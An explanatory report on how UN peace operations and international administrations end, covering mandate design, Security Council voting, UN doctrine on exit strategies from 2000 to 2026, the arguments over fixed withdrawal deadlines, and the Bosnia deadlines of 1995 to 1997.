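# Exit benchmarks and end-state criteria for peace operations and international administrations

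## What peace operations and international administrations are, and who can end them

A peace operation is a mission that outside states or organisations deploy to help end an armed conflict or to keep an ended one from starting again. In an international administration, an outside body temporarily holds some or all of the powers of government over a territory, which can include passing laws, appointing judges and running the police. The United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security, creates most missions of either kind. A mission's mandate is the legal text that sets its tasks and duration, usually a numbered Council resolution.

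Peace operations and international administrations are both temporary in principle. Deciding when one is over has proved difficult, and since 2000 the UN has tried to set written conditions in advance for a mission's departure, known as "exit benchmarks" or "end-state criteria". These conditions matter for a fair number of missions. The UN has deployed 71 peacekeeping operations since 1948, alongside 40 special political missions, according to the President of the General Assembly, speaking in August 2026 at the *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*.

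### The kinds of mission

In UN usage, "peace operations" means peacekeeping operations and special political missions. The *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*, which the Secretary-General submitted in August 2026, was the first review whose mandate covered both.

A peacekeeping operation typically deploys soldiers or police under UN command. The Council created the force in Cyprus, one of the oldest still operating, in March 1964 through Resolution 186, with the consent of the Cypriot government. Its main job is to watch a ceasefire line. Secretary-General António Guterres, briefing the Assembly on the review, distinguished such ceasefire-monitoring missions from "multidimensional" operations, such as those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan, which also support a political process and protect civilians. At the same meeting, Morocco's delegate listed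 the principles that are supposed to govern all of them: the consent of the parties, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence or defence of the mandate.

Special political missions consist mostly of civilians, such as mediators, election advisers and human rights officers. The Council set up one such mission, the UN Support Mission in Libya, by Resolution 2009 in September 2011, during the civil war that brought down Muammar Gaddafi. Guterres's examples ranged from an envoy's small office for Sudan to the panels that report to the Council on who is complying with its sanctions, so a count of special political missions includes quite different kinds of bodies.

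The clearest case of an international administration is the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK). The Security Council established it by Resolution 1244 in June 1999, at the end of NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, and for some years the head of the mission held all legislative and executive authority in the territory. The UN still counts UNMIK among its peacekeeping operations. "International administration" therefore describes the powers a mission holds, and a mission can lose those powers without closing. Something close to this happened after Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. UNMIK stayed open, but according to *KS i OKB-së*, a report from the Kosovo news outlet Telegrafi, it passed its powers to local institutions.

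Military coalitions are not on the UN's own list. The Council authorises them, but governments or an alliance such as NATO command the troops. Resolution 1031 authorised the NATO-led force that entered Bosnia in December 1995, and Resolution 1386 of December 2001 authorised the International Security Assistance Force in Afghanistan, which NATO took over in 2003. The Council adopted both resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to authorise force. Guterres told the Assembly that this kind of enforcement "does not necessarily require the strategic consent of the conflict parties". In Bosnia and Afghanistan, however, peace agreements had provided for an outside force.

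The distinction is easy to miss in a place with more than one kind of mission, such as Kosovo. According to *UN Documents for Kosovo* by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, the Council used Resolution 1244 both to authorise NATO to enforce the withdrawal of Yugoslav forces and to establish UNMIK. The NATO-led force, KFOR, is still there. Closing UNMIK would not end KFOR's deployment, and NATO governments could withdraw their soldiers while UNMIK stayed open.

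### The vocabulary of leaving, on an imagined mission

Suppose a civil war in a small country stops with a ceasefire. The Council sends 4,000 troops and 400 police to the northern province, where most of the fighting took place.

The *end state* is the situation the mission is supposed to leave behind. For this mission, suppose it is a north in which the national police keep order without foreign help and the former rebels pursue their aims through elections. An *end date* is a calendar date for withdrawal that the Council fixes in advance, whatever the conditions turn out to be. Suppose the Council picks 30 June of the fourth year.

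An end state is too general to guide a mission from month to month, so planners break it into *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a stated level of progress that the Council will use to decide whether to keep, shrink or end the mission. One benchmark here might be that the national police patrol all twelve districts of the province. An *indicator* is the measurement used to check whether the benchmark has been met, such as the number of districts whose police stations logged a patrol every day for the past six months.

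*Drawdown* is the staged reduction of personnel and bases. The mission might close six of its ten bases in the third year and go from 4,000 troops to 1,500. A *transition* is the planned change from one form of UN presence to another, including the closure of a mission. In the imagined country, the last battalion might hand over to a political office of sixty civilians. *UN Peacekeeping Transitions* (Boutellis 2012) describes a similar change in Burundi, where an integrated civilian office replaced a peacekeeping operation at the start of 2007, and a smaller political office replaced that one at the end of 2010. Boutellis uses "transition" more broadly than this report does, for any significant change in a peacekeeping presence, including the start-up of a mission and departures that a host government forces on the UN.

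The differences between an end date, a conditions-based exit, a benchmark and an end state matter as soon as a mission falls short of its plan. Suppose that on 30 June of the fourth year the police are patrolling only nine of the twelve districts. If the Council has committed itself to that end date, the troops leave. If it has chosen a conditions-based exit, in which withdrawal depends on stated conditions, they stay for an unknown length of time. A benchmark can also be met on paper without bringing the end state any closer, for example if all twelve stations log daily patrols but the officers never leave the main road.

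### Who can end a mission

Formally, the Security Council decides whether to close a UN mission. Article 27 of the UN Charter, the starting point for Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), sets the voting rule. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block the decision.

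In practice, three other groups can end a mission, or bring it so close to ending that the Council has little left to decide.

The host state is the most obvious party that can end a mission. Host-state consent is the agreement of the government on whose territory a mission operates, and a mission that loses it will struggle to import fuel or move a convoy. Boutellis lists four governments that withdrew consent or asked peacekeepers to leave within about five years: Burundi in 2005, Eritrea in 2008, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in November 2009 and Chad in January 2010. Such a request carries great weight but does not always end the mission. The Council closed the Chad mission by the end of 2010, although the exit benchmarks it had endorsed were still unmet. In the Congo, the operation took a new name in 2010, and UN peacekeepers were still there in August 2026.

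The UN has no army of its own, so its missions also depend on the states that send troops, which can withdraw them. Belgium did so in April 1994, after Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian members of the UN force in Rwanda, and within days the Council cut what remained of the force to a few hundred. A withdrawal usually has a milder effect, because another country may replace the troops.

The states that pay for peacekeeping are largely not the ones that supply the peacekeepers. Morocco, speaking in August 2026 for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up mainly of developing countries, said the movement's members supply the vast majority of peacekeepers. Most of the money comes from a handful of large economies. In 2012, Boutellis described the resulting dispute, in which the payers wanted smaller peacekeeping budgets and the troop contributors wanted higher reimbursement for each soldier.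 All member states owe a compulsory share of the cost of peacekeeping, and the General Assembly, where there is no veto, approves the budgets. A mission can therefore keep its mandate but lose the means to carry it out if the Assembly approves less money or large contributors pay late or not at all. The Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa*, an analysis of the 2026 review, describes a "chronic funding crisis" in peacekeeping, and Guterres told the Assembly that budget cuts had already greatly reduced the number of troops and police.

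In a military coalition, the same governments fill most of these roles. They supply the soldiers, pay for them and decide when to withdraw them. A Council resolution permits such a coalition to stay, but its members can leave while the resolution is still in force.

### Mandates that lapse and mandates that continue

A lapsing mandate ends on a set date unless the Council votes to renew it, so members who want the mission to continue have to win the vote. An open-ended mandate continues until the Council decides to end it, so members who want the mission to end have to win the vote.

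Under Article 27, the Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no veto, whether it is renewing an expiring mandate or closing a mission with an open-ended one. One permanent member can block either decision by voting no, and so can any seven members who decline to vote yes, since that leaves only eight votes. Blocking a renewal ends the mission, while blocking a closure keeps it going.

Mandates usually take the lapsing form. Galbraith calls such clauses "sunset provisions", which limit an operative part of a resolution to a particular period. One of her examples is a November 1994 resolution that extended a UN mission in Somalia to a specified date. The mission in Libya is renewed in the same way. For example, the Council extended its mandate for one year, to 31 October 2026, as Gulf Times' *Security Council renews mandate of UN Support Mission in Libya* reported. That date marked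 when the next vote was due and was not an end date in the sense given above.

The renewal did not depend on results either. Since August 2025 the mission had been working on a roadmap of twelve to eighteen months towards presidential and parliamentary elections. The first two months were for restructuring the election commission, getting two rival chambers to agree on electoral laws and starting to form a unified government. The mission missed that first milestone, due in October, but the Council still renewed it for a full year. An annual vote obliges members to review a mission, but they can respond as they choose, and renewing it may well be easier than agreeing on anything else.

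Resolution 1244 (1999) on Kosovo is the standard example of an open-ended mandate. The Security Council established the civil and military presences for an initial twelve months, to continue after that unless it decided otherwise, and it has not done so. The Secretary-General's report of 1 April on UNMIK (United Nations, 2026) still cites the resolution as the mission's authority.

The United States wants to end UNMIK. In October 2025 it told the Council that UNMIK was a "bloated peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers" and proposed giving its functions to other agencies, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Denmark and the United Kingdom wanted a strategic review, and Slovenia's delegate thought the time for one might be near, according to the United Nations summary of the same meeting. France was open to savings but willing to keep the mandate for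 as long as necessary, and Russia opposed any change to the mandate or the budget. The positions had hardly changed a year later. Sufaj (2026), in *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*, reported on 21 October that the United States was again asking for closure and that Russia and China opposed it.

Resolution 1244 gives UNMIK an open-ended mandate, so Russia's opposition to closing the mission is enough to keep it open. If the mandate lapsed unless renewed, the American position would be enough to close UNMIK at the next renewal. In 1999, however, the open-ended wording benefited the West. The resolution was a compromise with Russia, and a mandate that needed annual renewal would have given Moscow a yearly chance to shut down an administration that Western governments wanted.

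Host-state consent does not settle the question either, because Council members disagree about which state is the host. France, the United Kingdom and the United States recognise Kosovo as a state, while China and Russia support Serbia's claim to the territory. Kosovo's government says UNMIK's work is finished. Serbia's foreign minister called the mission "essential" at the October 2026 session, as Yeni Şafak's *UN envoy warns of Kosovo tensions but welcomes end to deadlock* reported.

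The remaining way to press for closure is through funding. In April 2026 the American representative, Tammy Bruce, said that UNMIK no longer had a governing, military or mediating role and urged the states that finance it to reconsider their support, according to Telegrafi's *SHBA kërkon mbylljen e UNMIK-ut në Kosovë*. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements*, the British statement at the same meeting, was milder and more specific, backing a proposed budget cut of 8.6 per cent. A cut of that size will not close the mission, but no permanent member can veto a budget in the General Assembly, which makes the Assembly an attractive place to press for closure.

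A third design, which the Council has rarely used, is what Galbraith calls a "trigger termination", a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Each clause has to specify who can trigger the termination, by what standard, and how long it then takes. Under Resolution 1021 of November 1995, certain sanctions would end a fixed period after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace agreement. Resolution 2231 of 2015, on Iran's nuclear programme, went much further by letting any one state party to the nuclear deal bring back the old sanctions. The state had to notify the Council of what it believed to be a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to prevent it.

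Galbraith thinks such clauses are lawful if they protect adequately against arbitrary use, and she favours more of them, mostly with a higher threshold than the one in the Iran resolution. Her political argument is that states will accept a resolution more readily if they know they can get out of it. These examples concern sanctions, but a peacekeeping mandate could in principle include a similar clause, under which the mission would close six months after the Secretary-General certified that the twelve districts had their patrols. If the mandate has only a benchmark, the Council has a reason to vote for withdrawal when the police meet it, but the decision still needs nine votes and no veto.

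## United Nations doctrine on ending missions, from 2000 to 2026

The UN Charter sets out how the Security Council votes on closing a mission but not when it should close one. Since 2000 the UN has tried to fill that gap with expert reports, internal policies and Council statements, which officials loosely call doctrine. Most of these texts direct UN staff, and the few addressed to the Council do not bind it.

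### The Brahimi report

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services studied how missions close in its *In-depth evaluation of peace-keeping operations* (1996), which looked mainly at missions that had ended successfully, such as those in Cambodia, Mozambique and El Salvador. The evaluation found that the UN had retained little knowledge from earlier missions. Staff in Mozambique reported that they could get no documents from headquarters or other missions on how to demobilise soldiers or monitor a ceasefire, so they wrote the rules themselves. The unit that the UN had set up in April 1995 to collect lessons from missions had three posts.

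The auditors also wanted peacebuilding to begin while the peacekeepers were still in the country, because a peacekeeping operation is often the largest concentration of outside help that a country will receive. Peacebuilding means work on the causes of a conflict and on the institutions that could contain the next one. Much of the rest of the evaluation covered administrative matters such as successor offices, liquidation and the disposal of assets.

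In March 2000 Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, to review the UN's peace and security work, which had failed badly in Rwanda and at Srebrenica in Bosnia. The panel's findings, known as the Brahimi report, appeared as an annex to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000). The panel wanted mandates to be "clear, credible and achievable". To that end, it recommended that UN officials tell the Security Council how many troops a task needed, even if members hoped for a smaller number, and that the Council leave a large mission's resolution in draft until governments had promised the troops.

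The panel's summary discusses how missions end in one short passage, which describes an end state only in very general terms. Many missions of the 1990s had gone to places where the fighting had stopped without a winner and some of the parties were not serious about peace. The panel argued that in such places peacekeepers keep the area secure while peacebuilders make that security self-sustaining, and that only a self-sustaining environment "offers a ready exit to peacekeeping forces".

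A clear mandate makes it easier to end a mission, since nobody can tell whether a vague task is finished, but clarity is not enough. The UN force in Cyprus has a clear job, but watching a ceasefire line has no natural end. The Council endorsed the panel's phrase on 13 November 2000, when it resolved to give missions clear, credible and achievable mandates, according to the United Nations' *Resolution 1327 (2000) Adopted Unanimously* (2000).

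### The debate of November 2000

Two days later the Council held a day-long debate on closing missions, on the theme "No exit without strategy". Peter van Walsum, ambassador of the Netherlands, which held the presidency that month, pointed out that the Brahimi panel had not specifically dealt with how missions end (UN Security Council, 2000).

He wanted the Council to discuss its own record. In a letter circulated beforehand, he wrote that the Council had several times ended a mission or cut its military component while the situation was still unstable, and that some of those places had then gone back to violence or chaos. He thought this was hard to reconcile with the Council's duty to help bring about a self-sustaining peace.

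Thirty-four speakers took part in the debate described in the United Nations' *Security Council Discusses Exit Strategies for Peacekeeping Operations* (2000). Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, wanted goals to determine a mission's timetable, and warned that warlords could often outlast a mission with a deadline. Argentina's ambassador agreed that objectives should decide, but said it is very hard to state when specific goals have been met in missions that deal with civil wars. If he was right, replacing deadlines with goals would still leave it hard to decide when such a mission should end.

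Van Walsum was more pessimistic than either. He told members that they could never guarantee to keep a mission going until the conditions for an orderly departure existed, because a peace that looked solid might "suddenly melt away". He wanted the Council to work out how to limit the damage when it had to leave early. The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, said that where the parties lacked even a minimal consensus, the Council had two extreme options. It could stay out or retreat, as it had in Somalia and Rwanda, or it could enforce a settlement and accept a long commitment.

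Others doubted that poor planning was the main problem. Egypt's delegate said that the Council had ended the missions in Somalia and Rwanda to suit the interests of some of its members. The British representative complained that the Secretary-General, the Council and the troop contributors endlessly shifted responsibility to one another. Bangladesh's ambassador worried that a preoccupation with exits would turn into a rule of no entry without an exit, which would keep the UN out of the countries that most needed it.

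### "No exit without strategy"

At the Council's request, Annan delivered the United Nations' *No exit without strategy* (2001) in April. It remains the fullest account of how the Council might decide to close a mission. Annan discussed the planning side of the debate at length but said less about the motives Egypt had complained of.

He began by saying that the Council considers closing or substantially changing a mission when the mission has completed its mandate, failed, or partly succeeded.

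Completion was the simplest case, but it required an idea of what a mission is for. Annan defined that purpose as lasting peace. Between two states, this means an agreed settlement with recognised borders. Lasting peace is harder to define within a state. Since no society is free of conflict, Annan described domestic peace as lasting when people can settle their ordinary conflicts without violence, through the institutions of a sovereign state and usually with broad participation in government. A mission aims to help the warring parties move their struggle from the battlefield into those institutions.

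He gave three objectives that had often led to success:

- consolidating internal and external security, through disarmament, mine clearance, court reform and a neutral police force
- strengthening political institutions and good governance, through elections, political parties, the media and measures against corruption
- promoting economic and social recovery, through the return of refugees, jobs, roads, schools and clean water

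The list is a reasonable description of a country at peace, but Annan gave no thresholds. Without them, it is close to useless as a test for leaving, because many countries that have never hosted peacekeepers would fail parts of it. He did accept that in some places the UN could hope only for a ceasefire and a stabilising presence.

In his account, how much outside help a country needs depends on how hostile and numerous the factions are, what capacity the country has left, and how committed outside powers are. In El Salvador and Mozambique the parties distrusted each other but had comparable reasons to want peace, so monitoring and practical help could be enough. In Kosovo there were many factions and no common leadership, and he thought an impartial outside authority might have to govern for a time. The most important condition for success was a comprehensive peace settlement that dealt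 with the causes of the war. Much of a mission's chance of leaving well is therefore settled before it arrives, as Annan recognized when he said that a good exit strategy results from a good entry strategy.

Some of the missions Annan counted as completed left work unfinished. The mission in Mozambique had met its goals, and the Council saw no need to extend it. But the mission in El Salvador closed in 1995 with parts of the peace agreements still unimplemented, and the UN kept a smaller presence at the parties' request. In the Central African Republic and Tajikistan, peacebuilding offices followed the missions. Annan advised the Council to ask, even after a success, whether the gains would last after the mission left and whether a successor would have the money to protect them.

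Annan's main examples of failure were Somalia and Angola, where the parties had refused to cooperate or keep their promises and the Council had concluded that it had to close the missions. Annan agreed that nobody can impose reconciliation, and thought that a peacekeeping force among parties bent on war could even hinder a solution. But he thought the Council was still responsible after it closed a mission. He wanted it to look for other tools, such as mediation or a regional force, and to try to reduce the humanitarian harm caused by leaving.

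In the same part of the United Nations report, Annan discussed two missions that had closed or shrunk with no strategy for what came next. One was the force in Rwanda, which the Council cut during the genocide of 1994. Annan estimated that the 5,000 extra troops that might have prevented or stopped the killing would have cost about $500 million a year, while humanitarian aid to Rwanda and the region later cost more than $4.5 billion. The comparison assumes that the troops would have succeeded. Nobody can know that, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison favors sending them even if success was quite uncertain.

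The other was the preventive force on Macedonia's borders, which ended in 1999. By Annan's account, it was carrying out its mandate and apparently deterring attacks when it closed, and he thought a continued presence might have avoided the border violence of 2001. The mission fits none of his three circumstances, because they sort closures by how well the mission was doing, and this one had not failed, stalled or finished its work. It ended because of a Chinese veto, which Annan did not mention.

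Annan saw a large "grey zone" between clear success and clear failure. For missions in that zone, he proposed asking whether the mission had improved people's lives, whether the country was better off than it would have been without the UN, and whether the gains would last after withdrawal. Where the outlook was poor, the Council might consider a smaller mission with no time limit. He thought the case for continuing was very strong if the alternative was renewed war and staying either offered a fair chance of progress or was the least bad option. This advice is humane, but it heavily favours staying. A fragile peace will nearly always seem more likely to hold with peacekeepers than without them, so a Council that followed these questions would seldom end a mission.

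Annan also pointed out that the UN funded peacekeepers more reliably than the work that would allow them to leave. Compulsory contributions paid for the peacekeepers, but much of that work, such as training and equipping a national police force, depended on voluntary donations, which often came late or not at all.

Two international administrations showed the difference a defined end makes. The UN was preparing East Timor for independence, after which its administration would close and a smaller mission would help the new state. In Kosovo, the mandate tied withdrawal to a decision on the territory's final status. No agreement on that status was in sight, and Annan saw no alternative to staying until there was one.

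An annex to the report lists questions for the Council to ask at different points in a mission's life. When members draft a mandate, they should ask how large an intervention is realistic, why the parties have agreed to it, what criteria will show that the mandate is complete, and whether a party that expects to win an election could return to war if it realises it will lose. During a review, they should ask whether progress is satisfactory and the original timetable still realistic. When they consider withdrawal, they should ask about the views of the parties and troop contributors, the money for any follow-on mission, and the advantages and drawbacks of closing compared with continuing. Completion criteria set in advance are in effect benchmarks, and Annan left the Council to decide them for each mission.

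### What the Council committed itself to

The UN Security Council replied on 25 September 2001 in its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2001). The Council's working group on peacekeeping had drafted the text, according to the summary of the Council's *Letter dated 24 September 2001* (2001). Such a note records what members have agreed among themselves. It is not a resolution and places no legal duty on anyone.

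In the central commitment, set out in the sixth paragraph, members agreed that "a major criterion" for scaling down or withdrawing an operation is successful completion of its mandate, resulting in political and security conditions "conducive to durable peace and/or a follow-on post-conflict peace-building process".

Almost every part of that sentence is imprecise. "A major criterion" leaves room for others, and the note's preceding paragraph lists some, including the commitment of the parties and the availability of troops and equipment. The Council could therefore cite the note whether it withdrew a mission for lack of troops or because the work was done. The "and/or" allows a mandate to count as complete when it has led only to another process. The note names no one to judge completion and has no separate criterion for missions that have failed or partly succeeded, although Annan had treated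 those as the harder cases.

The other promises are similar. Members agreed that "milestones" supporting a mission's exit strategy were essential, but did not say who would set them or what would happen if a mission missed one. They undertook to include peacebuilding in mandates "as appropriate" and to "give consideration" to Annan's questions, which does not require the Council to base its decisions on them. The note did not prevent the Council from closing the Chad mission in 2010 with the benchmarks unmet.

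The loose wording can be defended. A strict rule that the Council may leave only after completing a mandate would have kept peacekeepers in Somalia and Angola, where Annan himself thought closure was right. It would also have bound members to keep paying for a mission whatever happened to it, and they would probably have refused to adopt it. The Council might have accepted a duty to explain publicly why it was leaving before the work was done, but it did not offer to do so.

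### From closure to transition

Early UN texts on ending missions already covered what would come after them. Auditors wrote about successor arrangements in 1996, Annan's 2001 report has "closure or transition" in its full title, and smaller UN offices followed several of the missions he considered successful. Later texts refer more to "transition" and less to closure. This has encouraged the partly correct view that doctrine moved from closing a mission when its work is done to reconfiguring the UN presence, which means changing its size, tasks and types of staff.

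The first important text of the later period still dealt mainly with missions that had finished their work. In 2008 the UN's peacekeeping department published *United Nations Peacekeeping Operations: Principles and Guidelines*, usually called the Capstone doctrine, which brought the basic principles of peacekeeping together in one volume for staff. It set out typical benchmarks for handing over, including an end to large-scale violence, national forces able to keep order under civilian oversight, functioning courts and elected institutions. These benchmarks are recognisably based on Annan's objectives but are easier for a mission to check.

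When the Council debated exit strategies again in February 2010, the emphasis had begun to change. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon expected the UN to concentrate less on new missions than on helping existing ones, and their "successor presences", to consolidate peace so that they could withdraw, according to the United Nations' *Remarks to Security Council open debate on transition and exit strategies*. A senior official called benchmarks a vital tool for guiding drawdown and withdrawal, as UN News' *Successful UN peace operations must consider their exit at the outset* reported. The head of the UN office in Sierra Leone recommended following that country's example, where a small civilian mission had replaced a full peacekeeping mission, and called this a "less risky and less abrupt" way out. The approach was attractive partly because such an office keeps a political mandate from the Council,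 which the ordinary UN development staff in a country do not have.

The same year, the UN's Peacebuilding Support Office published *Monitoring Peace Consolidation*, a guide to benchmarking. It added methods for choosing benchmarks for a particular country, and for collecting and using the information that shows whether the country is meeting them. The guide was advice to practitioners, so it gave benchmarking no additional authority.

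In March 2012, under the British presidency, the Council again discussed transitions, this time focusing on how to preserve early peacebuilding gains, according to an International Peace Institute brief. In February 2013 the UN adopted a policy on transitions during mission drawdown or withdrawal. It asked missions to start planning early and to involve national authorities and the UN agencies that would remain. This was the first policy to treat a departure as a task for the whole UN system, and it applied to special political missions as well as peacekeeping operations. The policy covered how to carry out a departure, while the Council decided whether a mission had done enough to leave.

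An independent panel under José Ramos-Horta, a former president of East Timor, reviewed UN peace operations again in 2015. Its terms of reference covered missions for prevention, mediation and peacebuilding as well as peacekeeping, so it took the 1992 *Agenda for Peace* as its frame rather than the later Brahimi report, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *A Background to the Report of the High-Level Panel on Peace Operations*. The panel wanted political solutions to drive the design of missions. It also wanted the Council to give a new mission a political goal and a few priorities instead of a long list of tasks, then add tasks in sequence as the situation became clearer. This would make mandates more realistic, and it would also mean that the Council had not yet specified everything a mission must finish when it deploys.

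Under Guterres's 2019 planning directive, missions and UN country teams were to start joint transition planning 24 months before an expected closure. Two years is a sensible period for moving tasks and finding money, but the rule works only if the closure can be foreseen that far ahead. The mission in Chad closed within a year of the government's request, so under such a rule planning would have had to start at least a year before the request. Practice has been uneven even where there is time, and an internal UN evaluation in 2026 found early planning inconsistent.

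In September 2021 the Council adopted Resolution 2594, its first resolution devoted to transitions, which gave the subject more formal weight than the 2001 note had. The Council asked for early planning with national authorities, attention to the protection of civilians as troops leave, and regular reporting on how transitions were going. It also described a transition as working towards a reconfiguration of the UN's strategy, footprint and capacity. On this point doctrine did shift, because the 2001 note had named completion of the mandate as a major criterion for leaving. A reconfiguration can follow a completed mandate, an expulsion or a budget cut, and the same planning steps apply in each case.

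That breadth is useful to the people who organise a departure, because they seldom control the reason for it but still need to hand over prisons, radio stations and files on human rights cases. But it also makes a mission's success harder to judge, because a planner can report a well-managed transition from a country where the fighting never stopped.

The most recent text is the review of peace operations that governments requested in the Pact for the Future, a September 2024 declaration. In March 2025 Guterres told the Council that the review would aim to give missions realistic mandates with viable exit strategies and transition plans, according to Global Issues' *UN peace missions strained, with trust ‘in short supply’ and widening divisions* (2025). The report is dated 22 July 2026 and sets out 15 priorities, according to the Institute for Security Studies. The United Nations' *5 Facts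 about the future of UN peace operations* describes the report as a call for a "reset", with a sharper focus on peacemaking, stronger partnerships with host states, more agile operations and focused, adaptable mandates.

Focused mandates and adaptable mandates have conflicting effects on a mission's exit. A short list of tasks is easier to complete, which would let the Council return to the old test of whether the work is finished. An adaptable mandate lets the Council drop a task that has become hopeless, but also replace each completed task with a new one. If members revise the tasks every year, the benchmarks have to change too, and a mission can make steady progress without getting closer to leaving.

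## Fixed end dates

If the Security Council can give a mission new tasks every year, the simplest way to make sure it ends is to fix the withdrawal date in advance. Richard Holbrooke and others argued against such deadlines in the Council debate of 2000. The Council has still set several, including one it set in 2025 for the UN force in Lebanon.

In the mid-1990s the United States favoured end dates as a matter of policy. In March 1996 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, called for "sharp withdrawal timelines" in conflicts that did not touch vital American interests. Clinton gave up on deadlines in Bosnia the following year, but Jeffrey Stambaugh, an American air force colonel, thought Clinton had simply used them badly. His *Peacekeeping Exit Strategy* (2001) proposed that every mandate include a demanding but realistic deadline, which the Council would extend only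 in exceptional cases.

### The case for a date

The argument has four premises, and it is possible to accept some of them without the others.

The case for fixed end dates depends mainly on the premise that local leaders will take over sooner if they know when the foreigners are leaving. Stambaugh drew on Connie Gersick's research on work groups that lasted from an hour to several months. Every group changed its behaviour almost exactly halfway through its allotted time and then began to concentrate on finishing. He also cited George Mitchell, the American mediator in Northern Ireland, whose arbitrary date for leaving the talks gave both sides political cover for concessions. But Gersick's groups wanted to finish their task, whereas after a civil war some leaders would prefer the mission to fail, and others may spend the last months arming their supporters. Stambaugh recognised that peacekeeping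 was different and relied on the record of UN missions to argue that deadlines would work there too.

A fixed date is also supposed to keep a mission from lasting longer than it should. Host governments like the money and the visiting dignitaries, contract staff want to keep their jobs, and some poor countries profit from the UN's payments for their soldiers. Diplomats hope that a few more months will justify what they have already spent. In Angola the Council extended a failing mission eight times in fourteen months before closing it in February 1999. But a firm date also rules out useful extensions, and while an unnecessary year wastes money and sometimes lives, leaving a year too early can restart a war.

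The third premise is that countries are more willing to send troops if they know when their soldiers will come home. Stambaugh thought this was especially true of the US Congress and the Pentagon. The danger is that a government will choose a date its legislature will accept, regardless of how long the work takes. He conceded that the United States would probably never have sent troops to Bosnia without promising that they would stay only a year, but he did not think such a promise was anything to boast about.

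The last argument for fixed end dates is that they support self-government. Lake argued that open-ended missions create unrealistic expectations, undermine the local government and breed resentment. This argument is strongest for an international administration, because its officials govern people who did not elect them. It is weaker where the outsiders would hand power to people whom much of the population fears. A minority that depends on foreign troops for its safety may not see their departure as a gain in self-government.

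### Waiting for the foreigners to leave

The main objection to a fixed end date is that armed opponents can wait for it. Holbrooke, who negotiated the Bosnian peace agreement, believed that the first American deadlines crippled the agreement's implementation because the Serbs thought they could outlast NATO.

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense for a rebel group to wait for a foreign force to leave. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the group, and its chance of winning is 10% if it fights while the force is present and 60% once the force has gone. Each month of waiting loses the group 2 on the same scale, through spending, desertions and lost support.

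Fighting now is worth 10% of 100, or 10. Waiting *T* months and then fighting is worth 60 − 2*T*. Waiting is better when 60 − 2*T* exceeds 10, so when the end date is less than 25 months away. With a one-year deadline, waiting is worth 36, more than three times as much as fighting now.

All of this assumes that the rebels believe the date. Suppose instead that they think the force will leave on time with probability *q*, and that if it stays they will have to fight it with their 10% chance. Waiting is then the better choice only if *q* is greater than *T*/25.

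| Months until the date | Value of waiting if the date is certain | Confidence in the date needed for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | more than 24% |
| 12 | 36 | more than 48% |
| 18 | 24 | more than 72% |
| 24 | 12 | more than 96% |
| 30 | 0 | waiting never pays |

If nobody believes that a mission will leave on its end date, rebels have no reason to wait for it and local leaders have no reason to hurry. The date then loses both its main drawback and its main benefit. The worst case is a date that rebels believe and local leaders do not, because the rebels save their strength while the leaders fail to prepare.

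The same calculation can also support a deadline, because the 60% can change. If the government uses the time to build a competent army, and the rebels' chance after withdrawal falls to 40%, waiting is worthwhile for them only if the date is less than 15 months away. An 18-month deadline would then give them no reason to wait. Whether a deadline helps therefore depends partly on whether the government can improve quickly enough to make waiting not worthwhile for the rebels.

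Even without an announced date, rebels have an incentive to wait if they expect the foreigners to tire of the mission within two years. Stambaugh argued that outsiders need a plan for hardliners in any case, either to accommodate some of their demands or to remove them from power, because waiting for them to fade away had not worked in Bosnia.

### Bosnia, 1995 to 1997

President Clinton said the NATO-led force that entered Bosnia in December 1995 would stay for "about one year", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bosnia Stabilization Force (SFOR) and U.S. Policy*. The date came from a military plan, which Stambaugh describes as separating the armies, transferring territory between them, and training and arming the army of the Muslim-Croat Federation, one of Bosnia's two halves. The troops would then leave, and the Bosnians could choose between peace and a more evenly matched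 war.

The military work went better than almost anyone had expected. But Holbrooke and others in Washington also wanted to rebuild a multi-ethnic Bosnia, which included helping refugees return to places where they would be a minority. American policy gradually moved towards that larger aim, but the end date stayed the same. Refugees would not go back without NATO protection, so the larger aim required troops long after the military work was complete. The civilian High Representative, who oversaw the political side of the settlement, had no matching end date.

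Few decision-makers expected the deadline to hold. The main NATO allies had never agreed to it, and by May 1996 the press was reporting that senior American officials had privately assured them that the troops would stay longer. On 15 November 1996, days after winning re-election, Clinton announced that American soldiers would join a smaller follow-on force for another eighteen months, until June 1998.

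Kozaryn (1997) reported in *Clinton Says Bosnia Deadline Firm* that Clinton, in London in late May 1997, still called the second date firm, though he complained that civilian reconstruction was behind schedule and that soldiers were escorting refugees because there were too few police. By July he was publicly doubting the date. On 18 December he dropped it and said that any new mission must be "tied to concrete benchmarks, not a deadline", according to the White House's *Statement by the President on Bosnia* (1997).

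Clinton admitted that he had been wrong about the eighteen-month deadline but defended the earlier one-year deadline, because the original force had finished its own job within the year. One year was realistic for separating two armies, and that deadline failed because his government took on a different job without changing the date. The same defense does not apply to the eighteen-month deadline, since the wider aims were already clear by then.

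It is harder to tell whether the deadlines did harm in Bosnia itself. Holbrooke may be right that they encouraged Serb leaders to stall, but nobody learned whether those leaders would have gone back to war if the troops had left on the announced date, because the troops stayed. The deadlines also explain little of the speed of the early military work, because more than 60,000 well-armed troops were there to enforce it. NATO handed the mission to a European Union force in December 2004, nine years after the first soldiers arrived for a planned one-year deployment.

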